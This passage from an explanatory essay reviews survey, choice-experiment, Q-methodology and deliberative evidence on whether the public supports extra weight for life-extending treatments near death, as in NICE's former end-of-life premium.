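The survey's model gives dying patients a fixed bonus, whereas NICE's rule multiplied their gain, so it is hard to turn such a survey into a single weight. If the bonus for nearness to death equals three added months, a drug that adds three months gets a weight of 2, and a drug that adds a year gets 1.25.

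A person trade-off varies the number of patients. Suppose the health service can give six more months of life either to 100 patients who would otherwise die within a year or to 100 who would otherwise live for ten years. If someone picks the dying patients, the researcher makes that group smaller and asks again. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting societal preferences for burden of illness, therapeutic improvement*, tested a version that removed ten patients at a time until the person switched groups or had no preference. After a switch, it put five back to narrow down the answer. A person who thinks treating 60 dying patients is as good as treating 100 others gives the dying patients a weight of 100 / 60, or about 1.7.

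In a budget allocation task, people say how the government should divide its budget between groups of patients. Typically, one group will die within 18 months without treatment and the other within 60 months, and treatment costs the same and works equally well for both. Giving more to the first group implies a weight above 1 but doesn't show how far above. To find out, researchers make treatment less effective for the favoured group and see who changes their answer. Someone who compares gains and still favours the first group when its patients gain half as much as those in the second has a weight above 2.

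### What 23 studies found

*Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2018) reviewed 23 studies, published in journals by October 2017, in which people had to make trade-offs. Eight were consistent with public support for giving extra weight to patients near death, 11 were not, and four were mixed or inconclusive.

The reviewers had no fixed definition of support; they followed each study's own conclusions where they could and contacted its authors when unsure. Some studies were designed to answer a different question, so the reviewers had to work out what the results implied about life expectancy.

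This kind of tally counts every study equally. One study counted against extra weight surveyed 23 people from a small city about kidney transplants, while one counted in favor surveyed 17,657 people in nine countries. But people in the larger study were asked what they would pay for their own health, and someone who is about to die has little else to spend money on. Among the studies in which people decided on behalf of society and which allowed the necessary comparison, Shah and colleagues found that five supported extra weight and eight did not. The British studies, which matter most for judging NICE's rule, did not support it on the whole.

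### The largest British surveys

The same three economists had earlier published an experiment under the same main title, *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2015). In it, 3,969 adults in England and Wales each considered ten pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair the health service should treat. Without treatment, the patients would live for between three months and five years, in full health or at half of full health. Treatment could add up to a year of life, improve health or do both.

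People mostly chose the patient who would gain more from treatment. The economists ranked all 110 combinations of patient and treatment by how likely people were to choose them. Without treatment, patients in the top half would have lived an average of 2.3 years, and those in the bottom half 2.2 years. But the average gain from treatment was 1.2 QALYs in the top half and 0.3 in the bottom half. They concluded that there was little evidence of public support for prioritizing life-extending treatments near death.

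Their estimates are more consistent with a premium than that conclusion suggests. In the simpler of their two models, having one year to live instead of five raised a patient's priority for treatment as much as gaining 1.9 more months in full health. That is small compared with the full year that the best treatments in the survey added, but not compared with the three months that NICE's rule normally required. Under the formula above, it implies a weight of about 1.6 for a drug that adds three months of full health and about 1.2 for one that adds a year.

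Their other model included a bonus for treatments that met NICE's criteria for both life expectancy and added life, and people favoured those treatments. But when the economists defined the bonus by life expectancy alone, it was small and not statistically significant. The apparent concern for the dying may therefore have been partly a preference for treatments that add at least three months.

A survey of 3,669 people by Rowen, Brazier and colleagues, published in a journal in 2016, used a similar design and found more support for extra weight near death. It had four versions, in which the patients would have lived for 5, 20, 40 or 80 years if they had not been ill. In every version, people favoured patients with no more than two years to live whose treatment added at least three months, but most of the same people rejected such priority when asked directly.

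The size of this preference varied about sixfold with the patients' normal life expectancy. In the 80-year version, being near death was worth as much as gaining 1.84 QALYs. Applying the same calculation to the other estimates gives about 0.3 QALYs in the 5-year version, 0.5 in the 20-year version and 1.5 in the 40-year version. Yet the two groups in each question had the same normal life expectancy, so it gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The survey is good evidence that many people lean towards dying patients when they make such choices, but poor evidence for any particular weight.

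### When people can share the money

In *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria* (2013), Linley and Hughes asked 4,118 adults in Great Britain to divide a budget between patients with 18 months to live and patients with 60 months. About two-thirds gave no more to the patients with 18 months, and an equal split was the most popular answer. Chim, Salkeld and colleagues adapted the survey for 3,080 Australian adults in *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines* (2017), and about three-quarters gave no more to the patients with 18 months.

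Half of the Australian respondents divided the money equally, while about a quarter favored dying patients and a similar share favored the other group.

The Australian researchers then told half the sample that treatment would add three months for the patients with 18 months to live and six months for the others. About 24% still gave more to the first group, which implies a weight above 2 if they were comparing the gains. Another 55% split the money equally. They probably wanted to treat both groups alike, whatever the gain, rather than give dying patients a weight of exactly 2, because about half of respondents had also chosen an equal split when the gains were the same.

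In another test, treating the patients with 18 months to live cost twice as much, and the share of people who gave them more money rose to 39%. Some of these people may have wanted to treat equal numbers from each group, which required spending more on the more expensive group, so the rise may not show stronger support for the dying.

All these surveys compared dying patients with people who were also quite close to death. In the 2015 experiment, nobody would live for more than five years without treatment, and the better-off patients in the budget tasks had 60 months left. NICE's premium, by contrast, favoured dying patients over everyone else who uses the NHS. Support may be stronger when the difference in life expectancy is larger. In an earlier survey by Shah's group, most people chose to give six extra months to a patient with one year left rather than to a patient with ten, although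 a sizeable minority did the opposite.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues provided some of the better evidence for a premium in 2014, because they asked people both what they would pay for their own health and how they would choose between groups of patients. According to Shah and colleagues, both kinds of question showed that people valued six or 18 more months of life for dying patients more highly than temporary improvements in quality of life for other patients, even when the two were worth the same number of QALYs. But the patients differed in the kind of benefit they received and in how close they were to death, so people may have been responding partly to the difference between staying alive and feeling better for a while.

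### Nearness to death, severity and youth

People can easily confuse three reasons for giving a patient priority. The 30-year-old and the 75-year-old in the earlier example have equally little health left, so anyone who would treat the younger one first must have another reason, such as the younger patient's greater loss of future health or shorter life so far.

Chim and colleagues asked about several reasons for priority in the same survey, varying one reason at a time. The table shows how respondents divided the money when costs and benefits were equal.

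| Groups compared | More to the first group | Equal split | More to the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months to live, or 60 months | 26.4% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| Severe disease, or moderate disease | 52.7% | 41.8% | 5.5% |
| Children, or adults | 38.0% | 55.1% | 6.9% |
| Cancer, or another disease | 34.1% | 57.6% | 8.4% |

Most people supported giving extra weight to severity, and almost no one opposed it. For children, an equal split was the most common choice, but those who wanted an unequal split favoured children over adults by more than five to one. Nearness to death was the only criterion on which people who wanted unequal shares were divided about which group should get more.

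Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of public preferences in *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* They also found consistent support for giving priority to severe illness, but mixed results for short life expectancy. Support for putting cancer first was not consistent once people had to accept smaller health gains for other patients. This last finding is relevant to NICE's premium, which had gone only to cancer drugs.

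Support for giving priority to severely ill patients also has limits. When Chim and colleagues told respondents that severely ill patients would improve only a little and moderately ill patients considerably, the share giving more to the severely ill fell from about 53% to 26%. Researchers also define severity differently. Most older studies described it as poor quality of life, while absolute shortfall also counts the years of life that patients lose.

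Brazier and colleagues tested something close to absolute shortfall and found a modest effect. In the 80-year version of their survey, each extra QALY lost to illness counted for only as much as 0.027 of a QALY gained from treatment, so an extra loss of 20 QALYs would count for about half a QALY of treatment gain. The effect became much stronger when they excluded 1,442 people who appeared to have misunderstood the task. But these people had chosen a group with both a smaller treatment gain and a smaller loss from illness, so excluding them was bound to make the remaining sample look more concerned about severity.

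Some surveys suggest that people care about time as well as suffering. Shah and colleagues point out that three studies measured both, and in all three, people gave more priority to short life expectancy than to poor quality of life. The two reviews may differ partly because they drew on different studies.

Concern for the young rests on a different idea, the "fair innings", which holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, so people who have had less of it should come first. Abel Olsen tested this idea against nearness to death in 2013. Respondents strongly supported a fair innings, and how long patients had left made no difference to their choices.

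Age can also change how people respond to a dying patient. In the small study of kidney transplants, once the researchers revealed that the patient closest to death was also the oldest of the six candidates, nobody gave that patient the kidney. In a British study from 2010, people compared various treatments with one for 40-year-olds who would otherwise die at 60. They preferred to save patients from immediate death when those patients were 10, but not when they were 1, 40 or 70, even for the same gain in QALYs. If a survey doesn't mention age, people have to imagine it, and someone who pictures a young parent may answer differently from someone who pictures an 85-year-old.

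### Longer life or better life

NICE's premium gave extra weight to longer life near death, but not to better quality of life. Shah and colleagues found three studies that tested whether the public shares this priority. In two, people preferred better quality of life for dying patients, and in the third they preferred longer life.

The exception was the 2015 experiment, in which a QALY from added life influenced people's choices about three times as much as a QALY from better health. But when two patients had the same prospects without treatment, an average of 59% of people chose the one who would gain more quality of life over the one who would gain more time.

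*Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?*, a later British survey, found little support for extending the lives of terminally ill patients. The 1,496 respondents chose how a local health service should spend extra money on 100 patients. Only 6% put three more months of life for terminally ill patients first, while 43% chose better control of symptoms during the last year of life and 51% chose better quality of life for patients whose illness was not terminal. The researchers also measured the strength of these preferences with a person trade-off. By one method of averaging, respondents thought relieving symptoms for 37 dying patients was as good as extending the lives of 100.

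The 51% figure isn't a value weight, because the survey didn't state how many QALYs each treatment would bring. Better health for the rest of a person's life could easily be worth more than three more months of life, so those respondents may have chosen the largest gain. The comparison between the two treatments for dying patients is more informative, but it also compares up to a year of relief with three months of life.

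The same people chose between possible national rules. About 36% wanted the ordinary value-for-money test for everyone, and 20% wanted special treatment for all new drugs for terminal illness. The other 45% wanted exceptions only in some cases, and most of them named better quality of life as the reason. Only 64 people (4%) wanted an exception specifically for drugs that extend life, which was NICE's rule at the time.

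More recent Australian research found much more support for longer life. Kenny, Street and Hall (2025), in *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, showed 1,502 adults descriptions of the last months of cancer patients who had died. In each question, one patient had chosen palliative care, which aims at comfort, and two had chosen chemotherapy. Each description gave the time the patient had spent in hospital, active at home, partly limited at home or unable to do anything. Respondents chose the course they thought best for patients aged 35, 50 and 80.

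About 29% of people seemed to answer at random. The researchers sorted the other 1,070 into four groups:

| What people preferred | Share of the 1,070 |
|---|---|
| Longer survival, however the patient spent the time | 33.5% |
| A balance, accepting less time to avoid hospital or complete incapacity | 26.1% |
| Palliative care, whatever the patient's age | 22.5% |
| Active treatment rather than palliative care | 17.9% |

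The first and last groups make up 51%, so people were almost evenly divided between extending life and protecting its quality. Those who wanted a balance were more likely to choose palliative care for older patients. They valued eight extra months with some limitations about as much as four extra months of normal activity.

This looks very different from the 6% in the British survey, but the Australians faced an easier choice. They could choose a longer life for someone with cancer without taking care away from another patient, whereas the British respondents were spending a limited budget. The Australian results are a good guide to the kinds of care people want a health service to offer, but they don't show how much a dying patient's time should count against someone else's.

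Evidence also suggests that people see time in poor health as worse when death is near. In *Does context matter?*, a 2025 study, 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK compared health states with immediate death. Australians' choices implied that 15.5% of the states were worse than being dead when the question gave no context. This rose to 32.5% when the patient had three months to live and little support. Giving extra weight to every added month, whatever its quality, would sometimes reward drugs for adding time that the public considers worse than being dead.

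### What size of weight the surveys support

Research since 2017 has not produced a clear case for extra weight. *Methodological challenges and potential solutions for economic evaluations*, a 2023 review of research on care near death, describes the evidence for a higher weight as limited and inconclusive. In a 2026 experiment on drugs for rare diseases, *What Drives Public Preference for Rare Drugs Coverage in China?*, life expectancy without treatment accounted for only 6.9% of the total importance of the features people considered, compared with 49.5% for the size of the health gain. The health gains ranged from almost nothing to four QALYs, which partly explains why they mattered so much, but the pattern is similar to the British one.

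These surveys imply widely different weights. Depending on the version of the survey, the estimates of Brazier and colleagues imply a weight from about 1.3 to almost 3 for a drug that adds one QALY, and from about 1.9 to more than 8 for a drug that adds a quarter of a QALY. The 2015 experiment gives about 1.6 for three months in full health and 1.2 for a year. About half of the Australians in the budget task split the money equally, which suggests a weight of 1 when gains are the same.

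The best starting point is therefore a weight of 1 for nearness to death itself, though a somewhat higher weight may be justified when a treatment adds only a few months. NICE's weight of 1.7 is within the range of some estimates for short gains, but the surveys don't support using it for every qualifying drug, including one that adds several years. They also don't consistently support the weights of 2.4 or 3.4 that cancer patients' QALYs would have needed to offset the estimated losses elsewhere in the NHS.

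## Why do surveys of the same question disagree?

Surveys about priority for the dying likely conflict for two reasons. Researchers ask the question in different ways, some of which bias the answer. People may also hold opposing views, so even a perfectly worded survey would find no consensus. Better questions can solve only the first problem, which matters to anyone who wants to take a value weight from a survey.

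### What people would pay for their own survival

In four of the 23 studies that Shah and colleagues reviewed, people said how much of their own money they would pay for better health or a longer life. Three of the four found relatively high values near death. But people who may not live to spend their money have less reason to keep it, however valuable the extra time is.

Economists can work out how large this effect should be. Suppose someone with wealth w has probability p of dying. Let u be how good it is for that person to be alive with this wealth, and v how good it is for them to die and leave it to others. One more pound raises u by u′ and v by v′.

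If a treatment removes a small amount of risk, r, the person gains r × (u − v). At a price of m pounds per unit of risk, the person gives up r × m pounds, and each of those pounds would have been worth (1 − p)u′ + p v′ on average. The most the person would pay is the price at which the gain equals the loss:

m = (u − v) / ((1 − p)u′ + p v′)

*Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) derives this formula for people who have no access to insurance. The top of the fraction, the benefit of living rather than dying, is the same at every level of risk, so only the bottom changes. If money has no value after death, v′ is 0 and the bottom shrinks to (1 − p)u′. At p = 0.9 this is a tenth of its size when p is close to 0, so someone who would pay £1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk in ordinary life would pay about £10,000 for the same reduction when their chance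 of dying was already 90%.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "dead-anyway" effect, in which people should pay more for the same reduction in risk when they are more likely to die. In their Russian roulette example, a rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun than to remove the only bullet, because a player with three bullets left still has an even chance of dying, and money would be worth less to them if they died. People tend to feel the opposite, so survey answers may not follow the theory.

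The size of the effect also depends on how much people care about what they leave behind. The next table shows the formula's results for people at high risk, relative to a figure of 1 for someone who is almost certain to live.

| Chance of dying | Money worthless after death | Worth a fifth as much | Worth the same | Worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
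| 99% | 100 | 4.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

Pratt and Zeckhauser's example assumes that money is worth a fifth as much after death, which cuts the tenfold increase to less than fourfold. The last column is realistic for some people. Breyer and Felder point out that a parent whose family depends on a salary, and who can't buy life insurance, may value a pound left to the children more than a pound spent now. Such a parent would pay less for survival as the risk rose. Breyer and Felder also call the evidence inconclusive, and cite one survey in which people mostly offered more when their initial risk was lower. The theory is a good reason to distrust payment surveys, but it doesn't prove that they always exaggerate the value of time near death.

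There is also a limit to what anyone can pay. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that a community near a toxic waste dump might spend $1 million to remove a risk amounting to a tenth of one death, while a typical person facing that whole risk alone would hardly spend so much. In their model, the dead-anyway effect is more likely to outweigh this limit when the initial risk is high and the treatment removes only a little of it. This is roughly the situation of a patient considering an expensive drug for a terminal illness.

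This doesn't make a dying person's survival worth more when a health service is paying. Suppose the NHS can remove the same small risk for one of two people, whose chances of dying are 90% and 10%. If money would be worthless to both after death, the first would pay nine times as much as the second, even though each gains the same amount, u − v, per unit of risk. But the NHS is spending taxes, not the first patient's savings. That money keeps its value whether or not the patient survives, because it could pay for someone else's care.

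Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore judge public spending by what people would choose before they knew their own wealth or risk, and they remove the dead-anyway effect. On this reasoning, the two patients get equal weight, and a premium needs some justification other than what patients would pay.

In a 2019 study for NICE, Shah and colleagues put a similar choice to 2,401 UK adults. People imagined an equal chance of falling ill at 49 with one year to live or at 45 with five. Either way, they would die at 50 without treatment. Treatment would add a year in good health, but the health service could afford it in only one case. Only 18% wanted it for the case with one year left, while 41% wanted it for the case with five years left and 40% had no preference.

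When people thought about their own lives without having to name a sum of money, they showed no sign of wanting a premium. The researchers concede that this was perhaps the most contrived question in their survey. The answers also don't show why so many people preferred the case with more time. Some may simply have picked six years over two.

### Answer options, diagrams and ages

The 2019 study mainly examined how much a survey's design affects its result. People said which of the same two patients the health service should treat, one aged 49 with a year to live or one aged 45 with five years to live.

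The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the survey, half of which included diagrams. A third of the respondents had to choose one of the patients, another third could also answer that they had no preference, and the rest could answer that both patients should have an equal chance, as if by tossing a coin. Everyone who chose a patient then said how much smaller that patient's gain would have to be for the two to be equally deserving. The researchers counted people who had been forced to choose as having no preference if they answered that the gain need not be smaller at all.

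| Answers on offer | Treat the patient with one year left | No preference or equal chance | Treat the patient with five years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient or the other | 39.2% | 25.5% | 35.3% |
| Also "no preference" | 29.8% | 37.3% | 32.8% |
| Also "equal chance" | 26.5% | 41.3% | 32.2% |

Treating the dying patient was the most popular answer when people had to choose, but the least popular when they didn't have to. The option not to choose drew 9 to 13 percentage points away from the dying patient but only about 3 from the other answer, so much of the support for the dying patient in the forced version was probably weak. In a statistical model of the answers, having to choose raised the odds of picking the dying patient by about 66%, more than having children at home or having seen a friend or relative through a terminal illness, each of which raised the odds by about a third.

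An "equal" option also creates a problem, because some people may choose it whatever the gains, as in the Australian budget task. In a later question, two patients were identical except that one would gain six months and the other twelve. When an equal chance was on offer, 48% still counted as having no preference. Some of them may object to choosing between patients at all, and others may have wanted to finish quickly. The 189 people who answered "equal" to everything took a median of 9 minutes, compared with 14 for the whole sample, and in two of the three formats this answer let them skip the follow-up question. The option may therefore hide some real preferences, although omitting it exaggerates how many people have one.

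The order of the questions made a difference. Among people who saw the main question first, 37% chose the dying patient and 30% chose the other. Among those who had already answered some of the other questions, 31% chose the dying patient and 34% chose the other.

Careless answers seem to have slightly raised support for treating the dying patient. When choosing between a patient who would gain six months and one who would gain twelve, 190 people treated the one who would gain six. Of these, 55% had also favoured the dying patient in the main question. Both patients were labelled "patient A", so these people may have simply clicked on the first option. Without them, support for the dying patient falls from 32% to 30%.

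Diagrams, by contrast, hardly affected answers to the main question. Shah and colleagues had noticed in their review that surveys with diagrams were more likely to find support for a premium, but their experiment did not confirm this. Diagrams mattered more when people chose between better health and longer life for two dying patients. Without a diagram, 44% chose better health and 22% chose longer life, compared with 37% and 29% with one. People also preferred better health in a version where both patients would live to 80, so this preference isn't specific to patients who are about to die.

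The patients' ages had by far the largest effect. When the dying patient was 69 instead of 49 and the other patient was still 45, support for treating the dying patient fell from 32% to 14%, and 60% chose the younger one. Nearly two-thirds of the people who had favoured the dying patient in the main question switched to the younger one. How long the patients had known about their illness mattered less. Support for the dying patient fell to 24% when that patient had been diagnosed five years earlier and the other had only just been diagnosed.

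Shah and colleagues distinguish framing effects, in which people react to irrelevant features of a question, from the effects of relevant information. A coloured diagram shouldn't change which patient deserves treatment, but many people think age should. If surveys leave out the patients' ages and respondents guess them, two surveys can disagree even when their respondents share values.

### Choosing a patient and choosing a policy

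People's choices between patients don't always match the policies they say they want. Rowen's respondents, for example, tended to favour dying patients in their choices but gave only limited support to prioritising them when asked directly.

Shah and colleagues used this method too and found a mismatch in the other direction. In their survey, 32% of people chose the dying patient, but 44% then agreed that the health service should give priority to extending the lives of people expected to die soon. Among those who had chosen the patient with five years left, 41% agreed with the statement.

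Respondents could agree with a statement without giving anything up, which probably explains part of this result. About a quarter of the sample agreed that the health service should give priority to the dying, that it should give priority to those who benefit most, and that it should treat everyone alike, though these three principles can't all guide the same budget. The researchers also asked people twice about the statement on extending life, with different alternatives next to it each time. Agreement rose from 44% to 51%, and only 55% of people gave exactly the same answer both times.

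Rowen's result needs a different explanation, because people who agree too readily should also have supported the principle. Many people may treat nearness to death as a tie-breaker, favouring the dying patient in a close comparison but objecting to a national rule that always puts such patients first. A choice experiment combines thousands of these slight preferences into an estimate that looks like support for a rule.

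*Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* describes another study in which people made a choice and then said whether they agreed with the policy it implied. Some struggled to reconcile their choice with the policy, and others may have understood the policy differently from the researchers. A developer who trained an AI system on people's choices between patients could therefore end up with a rule that the same people would reject if they read it.

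### Picturing the last months

In the main question of the 2019 study, both patients were in full health until they died. Real patients near death are often in pain or need help to wash and dress, and surveys that mention this may get different answers.

*Does context matter?* tested how much the setting affects people's answers. Each respondent answered 20 questions, picking the best and worst of three options: two health states and immediate death. Ten questions gave no background. In the other ten, respondents imagined having a terminal illness. Depending on the version, they had three months or two years to live, with adequate or limited support.

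In the harshest version, the share of health states that came out as worse than being dead rose in the UK and Ireland as well as in Australia:

| Country | No background | Three months to live, limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The background had no consistent effect on how people ranked the different health problems. In the same Irish group, the most severe mobility problems took 0.37 off the quality score without the background and 0.56 with it, but the most severe difficulty with usual activities took off slightly less with it. The background more clearly changed how people saw death. On the estimated scale, full health and death were about 16% closer together in that group with the background, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

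Like any change in EQ-5D scores, this shifts the balance between survival and quality of life. If the distance from full health to death shrinks by 16% and nothing else changes, a health state's score of 0.3 falls to 0.17.

The paper suggests that ordinary scores may undervalue treatments that add a few months for patients in palliative care. That is hard to reconcile with its main result. If people see more states as worse than death when death is near, extra time in poor health should count for less and symptom relief for more. Respondents are therefore valuing different benefits when one survey describes a dying patient as comfortable and another hints at suffering, even if both surveys use the phrase "three more months".

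### Sorting opinions into viewpoints

The three-way split in the 2019 study could mean that people disagree, or just that many of them answered at random. When the researchers changed only how long the dying patient had known the diagnosis, 60% of people gave the same answer as before, compared with the roughly 34% expected if their two answers had been unrelated. Some people were surely guessing, but many held steady views that conflicted with one another.

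Choice surveys can't easily show what such views consist of, because the researchers decide in advance which features of a patient matter. In Q methodology, people instead rank a large set of opinions by how strongly they agree with them, and the researchers look for groups of people with similar rankings.

*Extending life for people with a terminal illness* (2015) collected more than 200 opinions from newspaper articles, a NICE consultation, interviews and focus groups, and narrowed them to 49 statements. Fifty-nine people with relevant experience or expertise, including cancer nurses, health economists, patients, clergy and drug company staff, then placed the statements on a grid from −5 ("most disagree") to +5 ("most agree"). The grid had only two places at each end, so nobody could agree strongly with everything.

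The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying patterns in many correlations. Usually it groups questions that people answer in similar ways. Here it grouped people whose rankings were alike, and the average ranking in each group served as a portrait of a shared viewpoint. The analysis found three:

- **Value for money.** The health service should get the most health it can from its budget, and no group of patients is a special case.
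- **Life is precious.** Patients who want a treatment should have it, and its cost should not decide the matter.
- **Wider benefits.** Value for money matters, but it should include things the QALY misses, such as time to say goodbye, and life isn't worth extending for its own sake.

The next table shows where each viewpoint places five of the statements, in shortened form.

| Statement | Value for money | Life is precious | Wider benefits |
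|---|---|---|---|
| The health system should get the greatest benefit for the whole population | +5 | 0 | +2 |
| All human life is precious | +1 | +5 | 0 |
| The NHS should withhold treatments that cost a lot for the health they bring | +1 | −5 | +3 |
| A few extra weeks are worth more when little time is left | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| End-of-life treatments are worth more than many treatments for other illnesses | −4 | −2 | −2 |

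The last two rows help explain why surveys conflict. Two of the three viewpoints lean towards the idea that a dying person's last weeks are especially valuable, but all three lean against ranking end-of-life treatments above many others. A survey about the value of those weeks could easily find support for a premium, while one about priority over other patients finds little.

The value-for-money and wider-benefits viewpoints are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.68 between their rankings. The life-is-precious viewpoint has almost no correlation with either. When 250 members of the general public sorted the same statements, only the first two viewpoints emerged. Half of the 16 people who defined the third were academics, most of them health economists, so that viewpoint may be less common outside professional circles.

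Wouters and colleagues applied Q methodology to end-of-life treatments in 2017, with a sample that included ten cancer patients or survivors. Shah and colleagues point out that, unlike all the other studies in their review, these two did not hold the size of the health gain constant. Q methodology can show which views exist and how they relate to each other, but it can't show how much weight a person would give to a dying patient's QALY.

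### How many people hold each view

A sample of 59 hand-picked people can't show how common a view is, so Mason, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Is “end of life” a special case?*, turned the three viewpoints into a survey of 4,902 UK adults. They chose six statements that set each viewpoint apart, asked people how far they agreed with each, and matched each person to the viewpoint with the highest score. They dropped one of the third viewpoint's statements from the scoring because it didn't fit with the others. About 49% of people matched "life is precious", 37% matched "value for money", 9% matched "wider benefits", and the other 5% were tied between viewpoints.

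These shares are less certain than they look. When the researchers counted only people who clearly favoured one viewpoint, about half the sample remained, and 70% of those matched "life is precious". The researchers also had 134 people complete the full sorting task. The short survey had put 74% of them in the right group, but only 44% of those who belonged in the third group, so it probably understates support for wider benefits.

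The share for "life is precious" may also be too high because the survey let people agree with as many statements as they liked, and few would deny that life is precious or that everyone has a right to it. Even in the original study's value-for-money viewpoint, both statements fell slightly on the "agree" side. In a ranking, people have to decide whether such a principle matters more to them than getting the most from the budget, but they can rate statements separately without making that comparison.

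Religious people and Labour voters were more likely to match "life is precious" than "value for money", while older people and Conservative voters were less likely to. But only a few characteristics made a difference. Mason and colleagues conclude that a panel chosen to reflect the population's age, sex and income could still leave out some of the public's views, and suggest choosing some members by viewpoint.

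*Are life-extending treatments for terminal illnesses a special case?* links these viewpoints to practical decisions. Its respondents rated the same statements, then chose a national rule and spent the extra local money. The table leaves out 61 people whose viewpoints were tied.

| What people chose | Value for money (558 people) | Life is precious (736) | Wider benefits (141) |
|---|---|---|---|
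| **National rule** | | | |
| The ordinary test for every drug | 56% | 17% | 52% |
| Special treatment for all new drugs for terminal illness | 8% | 30% | 11% |
| Exceptions in some cases only | 36% | 53% | 36% |
| **First use of extra local money** | | | |
| Better quality of life for patients who aren't dying | 69% | 35% | 62% |
| Better control of symptoms in the last year of life | 29% | 56% | 35% |
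| Three more months for terminally ill patients | 2% | 9% | 2% |

The viewpoints predict people's choices fairly well, which is evidence that the disagreement is real. People who put value for money first were more than three times as likely as those who see life as precious to want the ordinary test for every drug. But even among those who see life as precious, only 9% gave top priority to three more months of life for the terminally ill.

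Support for paying whatever it takes shrank as the questions became more specific. About half of the sample matched a viewpoint that rejects cost as the deciding factor, compared with the 20% who wanted special treatment for every new drug for terminal illness and the 6% who put extending those patients' lives first. A third of that 20% then gave the money to patients who weren't dying. Part of the drop may be due to differences in the size of the gains on offer. People may also find it easier to say that cost shouldn't matter when no other patient is waiting for the same money.

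### What better surveys could settle

Careful design could remove much of the disagreement that comes from the questions themselves. Researchers can leave out personal payments, which removes the dead-anyway effect. They can state the patients' ages and quality of life, and vary the order of patients and questions across respondents. They can also have people rank competing principles instead of letting them agree with all of them, and check whether people accept the policy that their choices imply. If two surveys did all this and still found different weights for the same patients, researchers could at least rule out the most obvious explanations.

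Some design choices, however, cannot be made neutral. Surveys that ask people about their own lives can get different answers from surveys that ask about other people's lives, even when both questions are clear, because the questions are about different things. The two "equal" options in the 2019 study also differ in meaning. Both leave the decision open, but one expresses indifference and the other expresses a belief that each patient deserves a fair chance. A researcher who offers only one of these options limits respondents to that attitude.

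Better wording also can't reconcile someone who wants the most health for the money with someone who thinks patients should get the treatment they choose. When opinion is this evenly divided, a small bias in the questions can change which side appears larger. A survey could measure each group accurately and report its size, but the average weight across the groups might be one that hardly anyone holds.

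Many of the people who put life first reject the fixed budget that choice experiments assume. In interviews for the 2015 study, some people said the government should find the money by cutting waste in the NHS, spending less on defence or controlling drug prices. Mason and colleagues treat this as a political argument about the size of the budget, not as a failure to understand it. A survey can still make these people choose between two patients, but their answers won't show how much extra weight they think a dying patient should have, because they don't accept that the other patient has to lose.

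## What do people conclude after learning about the costs and talking them over?

Some survey respondents who refuse to choose between patients may not know how the NHS pays for a new drug. In 2025 NICE held a public dialogue on severe illness, a series of workshops in which members of the public learned about the topic, heard from experts and discussed it before giving their views. Hardly any participants had realised that the money for newly approved treatments comes out of other patients' care. Most accepted extra weight for severe conditions, but most also thought that life-extending treatments for older people near the end of life shouldn't get it.

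### What goes into a dialogue and what comes out

Half the people in the 2019 survey for NICE finished it within about 14 minutes. The 2025 dialogue took ten hours over nine weeks, plus about three and a half hours of online tasks.

Moderators spent much of that time teaching. In the first workshop, they used Lego to explain opportunity cost. Each brick stood for a treatment that provided 10 QALYs, and once the base was full, a new brick could go on only if another came off. The moderators then showed people a larger brick, which stood for a treatment with the same benefit at a higher cost, and asked when it might be acceptable to add it.

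A dialogue mostly produces reasons and conditions, such as "yes, but only if the treatment works well", whereas a survey can produce a percentage or a weight. According to NICE's methods annex, a dialogue can show roughly whether people find the weights too high or too low, but not what the weights should be. Some researchers have still tried to get numbers from discussion. *It is not a scientific number it is just a feeling*, a small deliberative study of care near death, offers some exploratory weights. Its clearer finding is that both the public and policy makers wanted decisions to count the effects of that care on people close to the patient.

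### The Citizens Council's votes in 2008

NICE was already asking the public about these questions before it had an end-of-life rule. In 2002 it set up the Citizens Council, a cross-section of the population of England and Wales whose members served for three years and met twice a year. In early 2008, 26 of them spent two and a half days discussing the severity of illness and voted 24 to 2 that NICE should take it into account (NICE Citizens Council, *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness*, 2008).

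All 24 wanted committees to consider severity alongside the evidence on cost-effectiveness, and none wanted to build it into the QALY. They thought the QALY already partly accounted for severity, and that a further weight would make NICE's decisions harder to understand.

The members became surer of their views as they learned more. At the start, 20 voted to take severity into account, but only six were ready to say how, and those six split evenly. In questionnaires, the number who agreed that severity should count rose from 17 at the end of the first day to 24 at the end of the meeting. The speakers may have contributed to the vote against a formula. When members pressed one health economist for his own preference, he said he would leave the QALY intact. Another researcher suggested that weighting it would be premature, and two other invited experts argued against adjusting it.

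The NICE Citizens Council met again in November 2008, and NICE asked in what circumstances it should recommend treatments that cost more than its normal range. The Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) reports that two of the 29 members thought it never should. The other 27 voted on 15 possible circumstances and could support as many as they liked. The most popular, with 24 votes, was that the treatment is life-saving.

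Nearness to death was not on the list. The next table compares the main parts of NICE's end-of-life advice with the most similar circumstances the Council voted on.

| Part of NICE's advice | Closest circumstance put to the Council | Votes out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients have less than 24 months to live | None | No vote |
| The treatment extends life | The treatment is life-extending | 10 |
| Few patients need the treatment | The illness is rare | 20 |
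| The NHS has no comparable treatment | No alternative therapies are available | 19 |
| The NHS benefits from innovation | The treatment will encourage innovation | 21 |

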